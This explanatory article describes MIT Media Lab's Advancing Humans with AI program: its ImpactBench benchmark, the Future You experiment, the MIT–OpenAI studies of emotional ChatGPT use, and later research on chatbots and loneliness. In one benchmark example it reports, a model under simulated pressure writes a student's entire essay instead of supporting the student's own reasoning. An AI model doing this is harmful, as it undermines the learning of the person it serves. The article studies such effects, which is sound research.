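# MIT Media Lab's Advancing Humans with AI Program and Its Studies

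## The program and its aim of human flourishing

Advancing Humans with AI (AHA) is a research program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Media Lab, which develops new technologies and studies the people who use them. AHA researchers study how people respond to artificial intelligence, especially chatbots, and build AI systems intended to leave users better off. The program's stated aim is human flourishing, meaning that people keep their agency and sense of purpose, continue learning, stay healthy and have good relationships. It officially opened in April 2025. Its best-known work is a pair of studies of emotional use, loneliness and dependence among ChatGPT users, which Media Lab researchers conducted with OpenAI, the chatbot's maker.

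### People, funding and events

Pattie Maes and Pat Pataranutaporn lead the program. Maes is a professor of media technology who directs the Media Lab's Fluid Interfaces group. Pataranutaporn wrote his doctorate under her and is now an assistant professor of media arts and sciences, according to the staff list in MIT Media Lab's *Advancing Humans with AI (AHA)*; older descriptions list him as a postdoc. The staff list also includes fourteen other faculty members and senior researchers, and a program manager, Jennifer Pfister. The researchers' groups work on very different subjects. Rosalind Picard's group works on computing and emotion, Cynthia Breazeal's on personal robots, Mitchel Resnick's on how children learn, Deb Roy's on public communication and Tod Machover's on opera.

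Media Lab member companies fund part of the program and get access to all its research and events. Corporations, foundations and individuals can also make an unrestricted gift, pay for student fellowships on a theme they choose, endow a chair, or sponsor a single study under a statement of work that lists deliverables. The program's overview, MIT Media Lab's *Advancing Humans with AI (AHA)*, describes these options as a way for supporters to direct some of the research, which is notable because the program studies commercial products.

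The ChatGPT studies are older than the program. OpenAI and the Media Lab announced them on 21 March 2025, in OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), and AHA opened on 10 April. Maes's Fluid Interfaces group did MIT's part of the work. AHA has since listed the randomized trial among its own publications, and in that sense it counts as an AHA study.

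The program opened with a one-day symposium on the question "Can we design AI to support human flourishing?" MIT Media Lab's *AHA Symposium 2025* lists speakers who build AI alongside some of its better-known critics. Sandhini Agarwal of OpenAI, who had co-written the ChatGPT studies, shared a panel on "interior life" with the MIT professor Sherry Turkle. Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, the media entrepreneur Arianna Huffington and Jaron Lanier of Microsoft spoke in other sessions. The program has also run an online seminar series, in which Sunny Xun Liu of Stanford's Social Media Lab spoke on media technologies and social life on 16 April 2026. The second symposium, "Raised by AI?", took place on 28 April 2026 and focused on how the first generation to grow up with AI can thrive. It was also the first day of a three-day event for Media Lab members, though anyone could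 watch the livestream. At the symposium, the AI safety researchers Kevin Esvelt and Max Tegmark discussed guardrails and regulation. Pioneers of AI later released their conversation as a podcast, *What it means to be raised by AI* (2026).

### The founding argument

The case for AHA is that companies do most AI development and, because they are racing toward artificial general intelligence, focus on accuracy, efficiency, safety and bias. These are properties of the model, which are separate from its effects on people. Someone can lose a skill by relying on a system that is nearly always right, or grow attached to one that never lies. According to the same argument, few researchers study such effects, and designers can change them because they depend on how people and systems interact. This is why Maes says, in the MIT Media Lab's launch announcement, that AI is "also a human design problem".

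The distinction between a good model and a good outcome for its user is sound, but the claim that AI's effects on users have been neglected is less convincing. The Media Lab knew of no significant effort to understand AI's impact on people's social, emotional and intellectual wellbeing. However, OpenAI had already assigned its own staff to the ChatGPT studies, and other groups have since built tests of how chatbots treat children, people in crisis and users' autonomy. The claim that better design produces better outcomes is empirical, and the trial with OpenAI was partly an attempt to test it.

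The symposium's organizers pointed to social media as a warning. Its makers wanted to strengthen social ties, but polarization, anxiety and loneliness followed. The extent to which social media caused these problems is still disputed, and the chatbot studies have the same difficulty establishing cause.

### Whether flourishing can be measured

AHA divides its research into six areas:

- Comprehension and agency: critical thinking, and telling sound information from unsound.
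- Physical and mental wellbeing: changes in behavior, health monitoring and personal support.
- Curiosity and learning: lessons that adapt to a learner's interests and gaps.
- Creativity and expression: tools that amplify people's own artistic work.
- Sense of purpose: values, long-term goals and contributions to society.
- Healthy social lives: AI that strengthens ties between people and does not replace them.

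This list of topics does not yet define flourishing. In a March 2025 interview, Thriving on Overload's *Pat Pataranutaporn on human flourishing with AI* (2025), Pataranutaporn called flourishing "an umbrella term" and named wisdom, wonder and well-being as his own three concerns. A prototype benchmark from MIT Media Lab, USC and UC Berkeley used six different headings, which drew on Harvard's Human Flourishing Program. They included moral character and financial security, but none was devoted to learning or creativity. MIT Media Lab's *State of AI & Human Flourishing 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,025 Americans, also used the Harvard index to measure flourishing. In the survey, 79% called AI's overall influence on their lives positive and about 4% called it negative, but these are opinions, and people can misjudge how a technology affects them.

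In October 2025, with support from the philanthropic Omidyar Network, AHA brought together 80 experts from more than 40 institutions to help decide what human flourishing should cover. Their two-day workshop was on benchmarks, which are standard tests for scoring AI models. According to MIT Media Lab's *Workshop for Designing Benchmarks for Human Flourishing with AI*, it covered only three of the program's six areas: comprehension and agency, learning, and social lives. Each group was to collect risks and opportunities from research and press reports, choose situations and types of user in which they might arise, write these up as multi-turn conversations, and decide which replies from the model would be right or wrong. MIT Media Lab's *Towards Open Benchmarks for Human Flourishing with AI* reports that the workshop produced 26 categories of risk, 24 of opportunity, a set of concrete scenarios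 and a roadmap, though a working test was still a year away. The organizers then invited anyone with relevant expertise to submit measures, conceding in MIT Media Lab's *Open Benchmark for the Human Impact of AI (AI Impact Bench)* that experts "are unlikely to fully agree" on which behaviors matter.

The test came out in October 2026. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) loosely describe flourishing as a state in which the psychological, physical and social sides of wellbeing are all good, and break it into 809 metrics from 26 benchmarks. Each metric names one small behavior a model might show in conversation and labels it good or bad. A model passes by showing a good behavior or avoiding a bad one. For every metric, one language model writes three situations, each in a teenage and an adult version. Another plays the user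 for up to six turns and pushes the tested model toward failure, and a judge model reads the conversation and decides whether the behavior occurred. Testing ten models this way produced 48,540 conversations.

In one of them, a simulated student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and outline for a psychology paper. The model first asked for the student's own ideas. Under pressure, it did the student's thinking by supplying the thesis, the outline and then the whole essay. It still kept to a rule about honesty, later refusing to invent citations.

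| Area | Good behavior shown | Bad behavior avoided |
|---|---|---|
| All metrics | 68.7% | 53.1% |
| Privacy and security | 80.6% | 72.8% |
| Social relationships | 67.0% | 53.9% |
| Agency and purpose | 56.0% | 43.9% |
| Learning and skill development | 45.9% | 16.3% |

These pass rates were measured under deliberate pressure, so they do not show how often the behaviors occur in ordinary use. Nineteen outside experts checked a sample, and their majority verdict matched the automated judge in 83.3% of cases. The experts agreed with one another less often. On the four metrics that several of them rated, pairs gave the same verdict between 44.4% and 73.3% of the time. Agreement was lowest on "scaffolded learning", which means helping a student to reason without handing over the answer. The models also scored worst on learning, which may be partly because experts disagree about this criterion.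 On one benchmark, which tests whether models intrude on users' planning, the pass rate for avoiding bad behavior was zero, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues want to audit the benchmark before attributing the result to the models. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* acknowledges support from Google.org, Google's charitable arm. Google's two models ranked sixth and eighth of ten on good behavior, so the results show no obvious favoritism.

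This definition of flourishing is precise enough to score a model's behavior, but not to establish whether a person is flourishing. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues accept that a model can pass a metric on agency without making anyone more autonomous, and that no single notion of flourishing holds across cultures. To learn how AI affects people, researchers have to study people and measure narrower outcomes, such as loneliness or anxiety, that a questionnaire can capture.

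### Future You, a worked example

The program groups its work under three verbs: investigate what AI does to thinking, emotion and social life; invent systems that help people thrive; and inspire companies and lawmakers to act on the findings. The Media Lab counts California's Senate Bill 243, on companion chatbots, as a success of the last kind. Future You combines invention and investigation. It dates from 2024, before the program existed, and used GPT-3.5, a language model now long out of date.

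In *Future You*, Pataranutaporn, Winson and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that plays the user at age 60. The user answers questions about important people in their life, high and low points, and hopes for career, money and family. Software ages a photograph of the user, adding wrinkles and white hair. A language model then turns the answers into a "future memory", an invented life story told from age 60. For example, a user who hopes to teach biology in Boston talks to a retired teacher who remembers a struggling student passing the class. The character draws on this story throughout the chat and uses phrases such as "when I was your age". The chatbot is meant to increase future self-continuity, which is how connected people feel to their future selves. Earlier research had linked greater future self-continuity to saving money and better mental health.

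The team recruited 400 people for the experiment and kept 344, aged 18 to 30, after excluding those who failed attention checks or had technical trouble. It randomly assigned participants to four groups. In the final sample, 73 people talked to a simulation of their older self for 10 to 30 minutes, 103 chatted with an ordinary assistant, 76 only answered the life questions, and 92 did nothing between two rounds of psychological questionnaires.

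Future self-continuity rose by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale among people who talked to their older self through Future You. It rose by 0.22 in the group that only answered the life questions and by 0.06 with the ordinary chatbot, and did not change in the group that did nothing. Future You's advantage over each of the other groups was statistically significant. Anxiety fell by 0.68 points with Future You and by 0.12 with the ordinary chatbot, and rose by 0.21 in the group that did nothing. The evidence here is weaker, because the p-value for the difference between the two chatbots was 0.059. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two treatments worked equally well, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Negative emotions as a whole fell in both chatbot groups compared with the group that did nothing, so part of the benefit may come from chatting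 with any bot. Optimism and self-esteem did not improve. Agency, one of AHA's central aims, rose significantly only among users of the ordinary chatbot.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues took their measurements right after a single session, so nobody can tell from this experiment whether the effect lasted. The numbers are also inconsistent, since the statistics for the anxiety test imply 380 participants, not 344. In the March 2025 interview, Pataranutaporn said the group had not yet studied what happens when people stop using such systems, but that AHA would.

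Even so, the experiment can support a claim about cause, because the participants did not choose their group. Random assignment makes groups alike on average in everything else, including traits nobody thought to measure, so a later difference too large for chance is evidence that the treatment caused it. (Dropping people afterward weakens this a little, since those who drop out of one group may differ from those who drop out of another.) A correlation alone is not enough to show cause. If a survey found that heavy users of AI were flourishing less, AI might have harmed them, people in difficulty might have turned to AI, or losing a job might have led to both. Researchers often describe such patterns with a regression, which fits an equation to the data, such as later loneliness = a + b × daily minutes of use + c × loneliness at the start. The coefficient b is the average difference in later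 loneliness between people whose use differs by one minute a day and who started out equally lonely. The calculation is the same whether people chose their minutes or a researcher assigned them at random, but b estimates the effect of an extra minute only if the minutes were randomly assigned.

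## How the OpenAI studies measured emotional use, loneliness and dependence

The two ChatGPT studies examined affective use, meaning conversations with a chatbot that contain emotional cues, such as a request for support or an expression of affection. In the platform study, OpenAI's staff analyzed how people were already using ChatGPT and surveyed some of them. In the trial, an MIT-led team randomly assigned volunteers to different versions of the chatbot and followed them for four weeks. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes the platform study in full and summarizes the trial, which also has its own paper. The same eleven researchers, seven from MIT and four from OpenAI, wrote both papers.

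### What each side contributed

OpenAI's team built the tools for the platform study and analyzed the data, consulting MIT's team about the survey questions. Both teams helped design, run and analyze the trial. The partnership gave the researchers access that outsiders could not have had. OpenAI could analyze real conversations and follow individual users for months. For the trial, it supplied preconfigured ChatGPT accounts, including voices with personalities that the public could not select.

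It also created a conflict of interest, because OpenAI sells ChatGPT and stands to gain if emotional use looks rare or harmless. Its staff decided which users to study and what counted as an emotional cue. Nobody outside the company can repeat the platform analysis, because the conversations are private and the system kept only the classification results. Even in the trial, OpenAI removed personal details from the conversations before passing them to MIT.

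The studies had some safeguards against OpenAI's conflict of interest. The researchers registered the trial's questions publicly in advance, an ethics board approved it, and OpenAI published the instructions it had used to classify conversations. The papers also report findings that are awkward for a chatbot company, such as a link between heavy use and dependence. Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis* praised the project as the kind of self-scrutiny that Meta ought to do more of. The conflict matters most for the finding that emotional use is rare, because that finding suits OpenAI best and is the hardest for outsiders to check.

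### How the classifiers work

OpenAI wrote 25 classifiers to find emotional conversations without having anyone read them. Each classifier is a question that a language model answers about a conversation. Five are broad and check the whole conversation for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem or dependence on the chatbot. Of the twenty narrower ones, twelve cover the user's messages, such as whether the user is seeking comfort or says the chatbot is easier to talk to than friends. Six cover the chatbot's messages, and two cover exchanges between the user and the chatbot, such as one in which the chatbot accepts the title of girlfriend.

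The classifier for pet names shows how the two tiers work together. A program first sets aside any conversation that is not in English. The model then answers the broad questions, and checks for pet names only if the answer to at least one broad question linked to that classifier is yes. Otherwise the program records a "no" without running that check, which saves a lot of computing on conversations about spreadsheets or recipes.

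If the check goes ahead, the model receives the question "Does the assistant's message involve the use of a pet name", with "honey", "sweetie" and "baby" as examples. It can answer "yes", "no" or "unsure". It must disregard any story the user wants written, and may answer "no" when a message is too short to judge. In the sample prompt, a user calls ChatGPT their best friend and gets the reply "Neat!" The right answer is "no", because this classifier concerns only the chatbot's words. A single "yes" marks the whole conversation, and a user's score is the share of their conversations that are marked.

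This method can miss emotional cues and can also overcount them. If a chatbot calls someone "honey" in a conversation that triggered none of the relevant broad classifiers, the pet name goes uncounted. Long conversations have the opposite problem in the trial, where the model checked messages one at a time, since every extra message is another chance of a false alarm. Phang and colleagues tested how much this mattered with an adjusted score:

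score = 1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K)

Here N is the number of messages checked, m is the number flagged, K is the length of a standard conversation, and C(a, b) is the number of ways of choosing b messages from a. The score is the probability that K messages drawn at random from the conversation include at least one flagged message. If K is 10, a conversation of 40 messages with one flag scores 0.25 instead of 1. The adjustment lowered the heaviest users' scores relative to everyone else's, but those users still showed more emotional cues.

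OpenAI checked each classifier against only a small set of internal examples, so the results are better suited to comparing large groups of users than to judging any one conversation. Phang and colleagues use them to compare groups.

### What the platform study found

The platform study focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people hold spoken conversations with ChatGPT in real time. OpenAI had introduced the feature shortly before, in 2024, and the researchers expected speech to encourage emotional use. They compared a random sample of the feature's users with power users, who ranked among the top 1,000 people by number of Advanced Voice Mode messages on at least one day. Once someone qualified, the researchers tracked them for the rest of the roughly three-month study.

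The classifiers produced roughly 36 million judgments on more than 3 million conversations, about a dozen per conversation. OpenAI announced an analysis of nearly 40 million "interactions", apparently a count of judgments. The abstract of Phang and colleagues' paper on the Media Lab's website gives the number of conversations as over 4 million.

Power users triggered every classifier more often than the random sample did, and they triggered some, including the one for pet names, more than twice as often. Even so, most power users showed few emotional cues. The researchers looked closely at about 6,000 who held more than 80% of their conversations in English. For most classifiers, the majority of these users triggered them rarely or never, often in less than 1% of conversations. Only the top tenth of users for a given classifier triggered it regularly, and a few did so in more than half of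 their conversations.

For each person with at least 14 days of use, the researchers also fitted a straight line to the daily rate of emotional cues. Most lines were flat or sloped downward, but a small number rose. The data cannot show whether the chatbot or something else in people's lives caused the increases. They also cannot show how anyone's habit began, because people entered the group only once their use was heavy.

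In November 2024, OpenAI also showed an 11-question survey to people in both groups and received 4,076 replies, 1,743 of them from power users. The two groups gave similar answers. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to find talking to it more comfortable than talking face to face, though only a minority of each group agreed with either statement. Among the roughly 400 power users who answered the survey and held most of their conversations in English, those who called ChatGPT a friend also triggered more of the classifiers, which is some evidence that the classifiers detect something real.

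The survey was voluntary, and people who are attached to a chatbot may be more or less willing than others to answer questions about it. Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones, but the survey appeared only on ChatGPT's website, so it missed people who never used the site.

The concentration of emotional cues in a small group is the study's most solid result, because it holds across most of the classifiers and a moderate error rate would not produce it. The overall rate of emotional use is less certain, since the figures cover English speakers who used one voice feature soon after its launch. ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users at the time, so even a behavior found in one user in a thousand would involve more than 400,000 people.

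### How the trial worked

To test whether a chatbot's design changes its users, the researchers assigned the design at random. Each participant received one of three modes of conversation and one of three kinds of topic, which makes nine groups:

| | Options | What participants got |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | Text | ChatGPT with Advanced Voice Mode switched off |
| | Neutral voice | A voice told to be formal, efficient and emotionally distant |
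| | Engaging voice | A voice told to be spirited, to express feelings and to reflect the user's emotions |
| Topic | Open-ended | No set subject |
| | Personal | A daily prompt such as reflecting on a treasured memory |
| | Non-personal | A daily prompt such as learning to budget |

The participants were adults in the United States, recruited online and paid $100 for completing the study. They were to talk to ChatGPT, then running on the GPT-4o model, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and could use it more if they liked. People in the voice groups could still type, so the modes were not fully separated. Nearly 70% of those who finished had never used ChatGPT's voice mode before, so it was new to most of the voice users.

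Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished. The others dropped out or failed to meet the conditions, which included filling in every weekly survey and holding at least ten conversations in the assigned mode. The nine final groups were similar in size, with 99 people in the smallest. Still, losing 61% of participants weakens the comparison between groups much more than the exclusions in the Future You experiment did.

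### The four outcomes

The researchers measured four outcomes by questionnaire and averaged each person's answers into a score.

| Outcome | What it measures | Range | Sample item | First measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | Feeling isolated or without companionship | 1–4 | "I feel left out" | Before the study |
| Socialization | Contact and closeness with family and friends | 0–5 | Number of friends seen or heard from since last week | Before the study |
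| Emotional dependence | Needing the chatbot and being distressed when separated from it | 1–5 | "I think I am emotionally dependent on the chatbot" | After week one |
| Problematic use | Excessive or compulsive use with harmful consequences | 1–5 | "I progressively spend more time on the chatbot" | After week one |

Loneliness and socialization are separate measures because a person can see many people and still feel alone. The socialization score is a crude measure of change over a four-week study because only two of its six questions ask about recent contact. The other four ask how many relatives and friends a person can confide in or call on for help, and those numbers seldom change in a month.

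The team took the scale for emotional dependence from research on relationships between people and reworded it to refer to a chatbot. Participants first answered it, along with the scale for problematic use, after a week with their assigned chatbot, since the questions make little sense to someone who has not used it yet. As a result, the trial cannot detect any dependence that formed in the first week and then stayed level, because it would be part of the starting score.

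Usage duration was easy to measure for speech but not for text, because the researchers could add up the lengths of the audio clips. To treat everyone alike, they estimated duration from the timing of messages. If the next message came within a minute, they counted the gap between the two. Otherwise, they counted 15 seconds. If someone spent five minutes composing a long message, this method would therefore count very little of that time.

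### What the March version reported

By this estimate, participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, barely more than the required five. The trial is therefore mostly a study of light use, though a few participants far exceeded the minimum. Among the tenth of participants with the heaviest use, the most common assignment was the engaging voice with no set topic.

Participants as a whole became slightly less lonely and socialized slightly less. Both scores fell by about 0.02 points a week, or less than a tenth of a point over the study. These changes provide almost no evidence about ChatGPT's effects, because the trial had no group that went without a chatbot. The time of year or the repeated questionnaires could just as easily have caused them.

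To compare participants with one another, the researchers used regressions that predicted each final score from the person's starting score, assigned mode and topic, usage duration, age and gender. The March version of the trial paper, which its authors revised in October, drew its main findings from coefficients like these:

| Difference in final score | Loneliness | Socialization | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
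|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavier daily use (one standard deviation) | +0.034 | −0.054 | +0.106 | +0.040 |
| Neutral voice, compared with text | −0.040 | +0.012 (n.s.) | −0.074 | −0.029 |
| Engaging voice, compared with text | −0.034 | +0.030 (n.s.) | −0.114 | −0.041 |
| Personal topics, compared with open-ended | +0.032 | −0.012 (n.s.) | −0.058 | −0.030 |
| Non-personal topics, compared with open-ended | +0.022 (n.s.) | −0.030 (n.s.) | +0.018 (n.s.) | +0.014 (n.s.) |

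The standard deviation measures how much usage varied between participants, and "n.s." means not statistically significant. All the differences are small, and the largest is about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale.

Heavier users had worse scores on all four outcomes. Phang and colleagues also divided participants into ten groups by usage and found that socialization fell significantly in the heaviest-using groups, while dependence and problematic use rose. However, participants chose how long to continue beyond five minutes, and neither of the researchers' two preregistered questions was about usage duration. Phang told Platformer that these results were "correlations from a preliminary study". People who trusted the chatbot or saw it as a friend were also more dependent on it, but the same caution applies because they rated the chatbot at the end of the study, when dependence could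 already have influenced the ratings.

When the regressions held estimated usage time constant, users of either voice appeared to end up less lonely, less dependent and with less problematic use than text users. OpenAI summarized this as better well-being when people used voice briefly and worse outcomes with prolonged daily use. The regressions support the claim about prolonged use only for the neutral voice, whose advantage over text on problematic use disappeared at about one standard deviation above average usage. Heavier use barely changed how the engaging voice compared with text.

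Holding duration constant also weakens the case that voice itself caused the apparent benefit. The engaging voice group used ChatGPT for about 1.9 minutes a day longer than the text group, and the duration estimate tends to miss time spent typing. A text user with the same recorded minutes as a typical voice user was therefore an unusually heavy user for the text group, and perhaps already more prone to dependence. Comparing the two could make voice look beneficial even if it had no effect. In the October version, the researchers report no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

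### Why text was more emotional than voice

The researchers had expected a humanlike voice to draw people into more emotional conversations, but in the trial, text users shared problems and sought support more often than voice users did, and disclosed more about themselves. The engaging voice expressed more emotion than the neutral one, but its users did not consistently express more in return. OpenAI's data from ordinary use did seem to match the researchers' expectation. In a preliminary sample of 398,707 conversations, most classifiers flagged voice conversations three to ten times as often as text conversations.

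Phang and colleagues explain the contradiction by self-selection. On the open platform, people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice, which makes voice look like the cause. The pattern disappeared when the researchers assigned participants a mode.

It is less clear why text would be more emotional. Typing is more private than speaking, especially in public, and may make it easier to confide in a chatbot. The text chatbot also showed empathy more often, in an average of 47% of its messages, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral voice. It failed to notice that a user was uncomfortable or needed space in about 3% of messages, compared with 14% for the engaging voice, possibly because the voice sometimes cut people off. Part of the gap may also come from the measurement, since these classifiers analyze words and cannot detect a tremble or a warm tone.

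## Whether heavy chatbot use makes people lonelier

In the trial, people who used ChatGPT more finished slightly lonelier than others who had started out equally lonely. Several news outlets reported this correlation as an effect. The Star's *Generative AI* (2025), an AFP story, describes loneliness and dependency as rising with the number of interactions, which implies that people grew lonelier as they talked more. Participants as a whole became very slightly less lonely over the four weeks. Tech.co's *Study Finds ChatGPT Is Addictive* makes an even stronger claim in its headline, though the researchers only asked people to rate their own habits and diagnosed nobody with addiction.

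Bloomberg's reporters were more careful, writing that higher use "may correspond with" loneliness in a story MIT Media Lab reposted as *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*. The radio program Marketplace interviewed the trial's first author, Cathy Mengying Fang, then a second-year doctoral student, under a headline that MIT Media Lab kept in *Study finds extensive AI chatbot use can deepen feelings of loneliness*. Asked whether chatbots relieve loneliness or worsen isolation, Fang said the answer so far was complicated.

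OpenAI's phrase "nearly 40 million interactions" can also be misread. It apparently refers to automated judgments, but it can suggest that OpenAI gave MIT 40 million conversations.

### What changed in October

The October version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) no longer reports the March finding that voice users ended up less lonely and less dependent than text users. The researchers detected no significant effects of the assigned conditions on how people felt afterward, although the conditions did change how the chatbot and its users talked to each other.

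The correlations with usage and with trust in the chatbot remain. Participants who chose to use it more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever experimental condition they were in. In 2026, the technology news site 404 Media was still quoting the older findings from the March abstract in a story about a different experiment.

Fang and colleagues do not explain in the new abstract what they did differently. The March analysis had a weakness that could account for at least part of the change, which is that it held usage duration constant even though the assigned mode affected duration. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day, neutral voice users 5.56 and engaging voice users 6.16. In a simple regression, two versions of the voice effect are related as follows:

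difference between groups as assigned = difference at equal duration + (slope for duration × extra duration in the voice group)

Only the left-hand side compares the groups as they were randomly assigned. The March coefficients for the engaging voice are the first term on the right. For loneliness, that term was −0.034, and the slope was +0.034 per standard deviation of usage. If, for illustration, the engaging voice group used ChatGPT half a standard deviation more than the text group, the difference between the groups as assigned would be about −0.034 + 0.034 × 0.5 = −0.017, half the March figure. The sum is approximate because the March regressions also let the slope differ between conditions. The term and the slope also have opposite signs for dependence and problematic use, so the same cancellation happens there. Holding duration constant undoes part of the randomization because it compares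 typical voice users with unusually heavy text users.

### Did loneliness come first?

Five researchers had already objected to the March version in a commentary published in May 2025. Their main objection was reverse causation. Participants chose how long to talk to the chatbot beyond the required five minutes, so those who were already lonely or distressed may have talked to it more.

The critics also thought the comparison group was badly chosen. The March regressions compared personal and non-personal topics with open-ended conversation, in which people could talk about anything, including their feelings. The critics would have preferred to use the non-personal group as a sort of placebo. Subtracting one March coefficient from the other shows that people with personal topics finished 0.076 points lower on emotional dependence and 0.044 lower on problematic use than people with non-personal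 topics, but 0.010 higher on loneliness. These differences are tiny, and after October there is little reason to trust any of them.

The critics also objected that both the usage and the effects were small. The heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day, and the strongest effect the critics found in the regressions on conversation topics was about 0.05. They doubted that such brief use could make anyone lonelier. The brief use equally weakens the case that chatbots are harmless, because a trial of light use could easily miss a harm that takes hours a day to appear. The critics accept that missing evidence of harm is not evidence of safety. They are less cautious about the average fall in loneliness, which they call the main takeaway, "especially after interacting with an engaging voice-based chatbot". But the trial had no group without a chatbot to compare that fall with, and the advantage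 of the engaging voice disappeared in the revision.

The critics invented a participant called Jonny to show how the regression could mislead. He starts with the highest possible loneliness score, 32 (eight questions worth up to 4 points each), uses the chatbot often, and ends with a score of 22. They argue that because he is still lonelier than most people, the regression will associate his heavy use with a high final score and not reflect his improvement.

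This example fails, because the regression adjusts for where Jonny started. In the March results, each extra point of loneliness at the start added 0.877 points to the predicted final score. Suppose that the average participant scored 16 at both ends of the study. The prediction for someone who started at 32 and had average usage is then

16 + 0.877 × (32 − 16) ≈ 30

Jonny finishes 8 points below that. Because he is a heavy user who did better than predicted, his result would weaken the link between usage and loneliness, and enough results like his would reverse it.

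As a remedy, the critics proposed predicting the change in loneliness instead of the final score. If the starting score stays in the equation, the slope for usage is exactly the same, because subtracting the starting score from both sides changes only that score's own coefficient, from 0.877 to −0.123.

Their wider point is still right, though Jonny's example doesn't show why. A questionnaire measures loneliness with error. Two people may both score 16 on the first day even though one is usually lonelier and is having an unusually good week. If lonely people tend to use chatbots more, then among people with the same starting score, the heavier users will on average be lonelier than their scores suggest. Four weeks later they will on average score higher, even if the chatbot had no effect. Adjusting for the starting score therefore removes only part of the initial difference in loneliness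 between heavier and lighter users.

Events during the month can also increase both loneliness and chatbot use. For example, someone whose partner leaves in the second week may become lonelier and start talking to ChatGPT every evening. Researchers cannot adjust for that using measurements taken before the study. Because the effects are only a few hundredths of a point, a small number of such people could produce the whole correlation.

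### Following people for a year

In a study in *Psychological Science*, Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed the same group of more than 2,000 adults in four English-speaking countries every four months for a year. This let them test whether chatbot use in one survey predicted loneliness in the next, and whether loneliness predicted later use. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that between 26% and 30% of participants in each survey used chatbots socially.

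The result depended on the measure used. With a single question about emotional isolation, more social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness later. With a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

The second result directly supports reverse causation as at least part of the explanation. A survey of 1,131 users of Character.AI, where people design characters and chat with them, is consistent with this: people with small social networks were more likely to use the service for companionship. PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026) nonetheless presents the chatbot as the likely cause in its headline.

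Folk and Dunn's first result suggests that chatbots may also make loneliness worse, but it rests on one question, and the broader measure should have picked up a real decline in people's social lives. Hedrih also reports the researchers' warning that some analyses were exploratory. Measuring chatbot use before loneliness rules out the simplest form of reverse causation, in which people's current loneliness explains their current use. But a bereavement or a move to a new city between waves could still explain the result, as could a slow decline that leads people to chatbots before it shows up on the questionnaire.

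### Experiments with a comparison group

Researchers can avoid this problem by deciding at random who talks to a chatbot and who does something else, which the MIT and OpenAI trial did not do. At least three experiments lasting two weeks or more now have such a comparison:

| Participants | Daily task with AI | Compared with | Length | Result for loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-semester students in Canada | Messaging a supportive chatbot | Messaging another student, or writing one sentence in a journal | 2 weeks | Fell about 2%, as with journaling. Fell about 9% with another student |
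| Volunteers given a companion chatbot | At least 10 minutes of conversation | Word games | 3 weeks | No significant difference |
| Adults in France | One personal conversation with an AI tool of their choice | Life as usual | 4 weeks | Rose |

Ruo-Ning Li ran the student experiment with Folk, Dunn and two others. The study was preregistered, according to the abstract reproduced in beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, and its 296 students took part through Discord, a messaging platform. The chatbot, Sam, was built to behave like an ideal supportive friend, and by the researchers' measure it expressed more empathy than the human partners did. Conversations seem to have eased bad moods, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), but only the students who texted another student became significantly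 less lonely. They were also the most likely to carry on after the study ended.

Li's explanation is that people need to give support as well as receive it, and a chatbot needs none. Consistent with this, students were more likely to respond in kind to a person's empathy than to Sam's. Another possible explanation is that the human pairs, as the science writer Metko notes, met face to face at the start, so those students gained an acquaintance on campus as well as someone to text. The comparison between Sam and the journal doesn't have this problem, and it showed no difference in loneliness. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) nevertheless says in its headline that talking to a chatbot "will just make you lonelier", although the article reports that loneliness fell by 2% in the chatbot group.

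*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) had a similar result. Participants talked to a companion chatbot or played word games on an average of 6.6 days a week, and the researchers found no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. The chatbot group reported a stronger desire to connect socially than the word-game group, at 1.95 against 1.46 after one week and 1.94 against 1.49 after two. This is evidence against the idea that a chatbot satisfies the desire for company, though wanting company is also close to being lonely.

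Chatbots can briefly relieve loneliness. In one experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), people's loneliness fell about as much after talking to an AI companion as after talking to another person. This is compatible with Li's results if the relief fades within hours.

The French experiment is much larger and has the worst news for chatbots. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Well-Being*, published their plan that January, before the main study. They meant to recruit 10,000 adults from an online panel. A computer would assign half of them to hold at least one short conversation a day with a chatbot about their experiences, feelings, goals or worries, and the other half would carry on as before. The three economists did not commit themselves to a direction. Talking to an AI might help people sort out their problems, or it might keep them brooding, and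 it might lead them back to friends or take the place of friends. Their main equation was:

loneliness after 28 days = a + b × (assigned to AI) + c × loneliness at the start + terms for age, gender, education and other traits

This closely resembles the regressions in the MIT and OpenAI trial, except that people were randomly assigned to the AI group, so b can be read as a causal effect. The plan was to analyze people in the group they were assigned to, whether or not they had followed the instructions. This dilutes the effect, because some people in the AI group will have skipped conversations and some in the other group will have used chatbots anyway. But it avoids comparing the diligent members of one group with everyone in the other.

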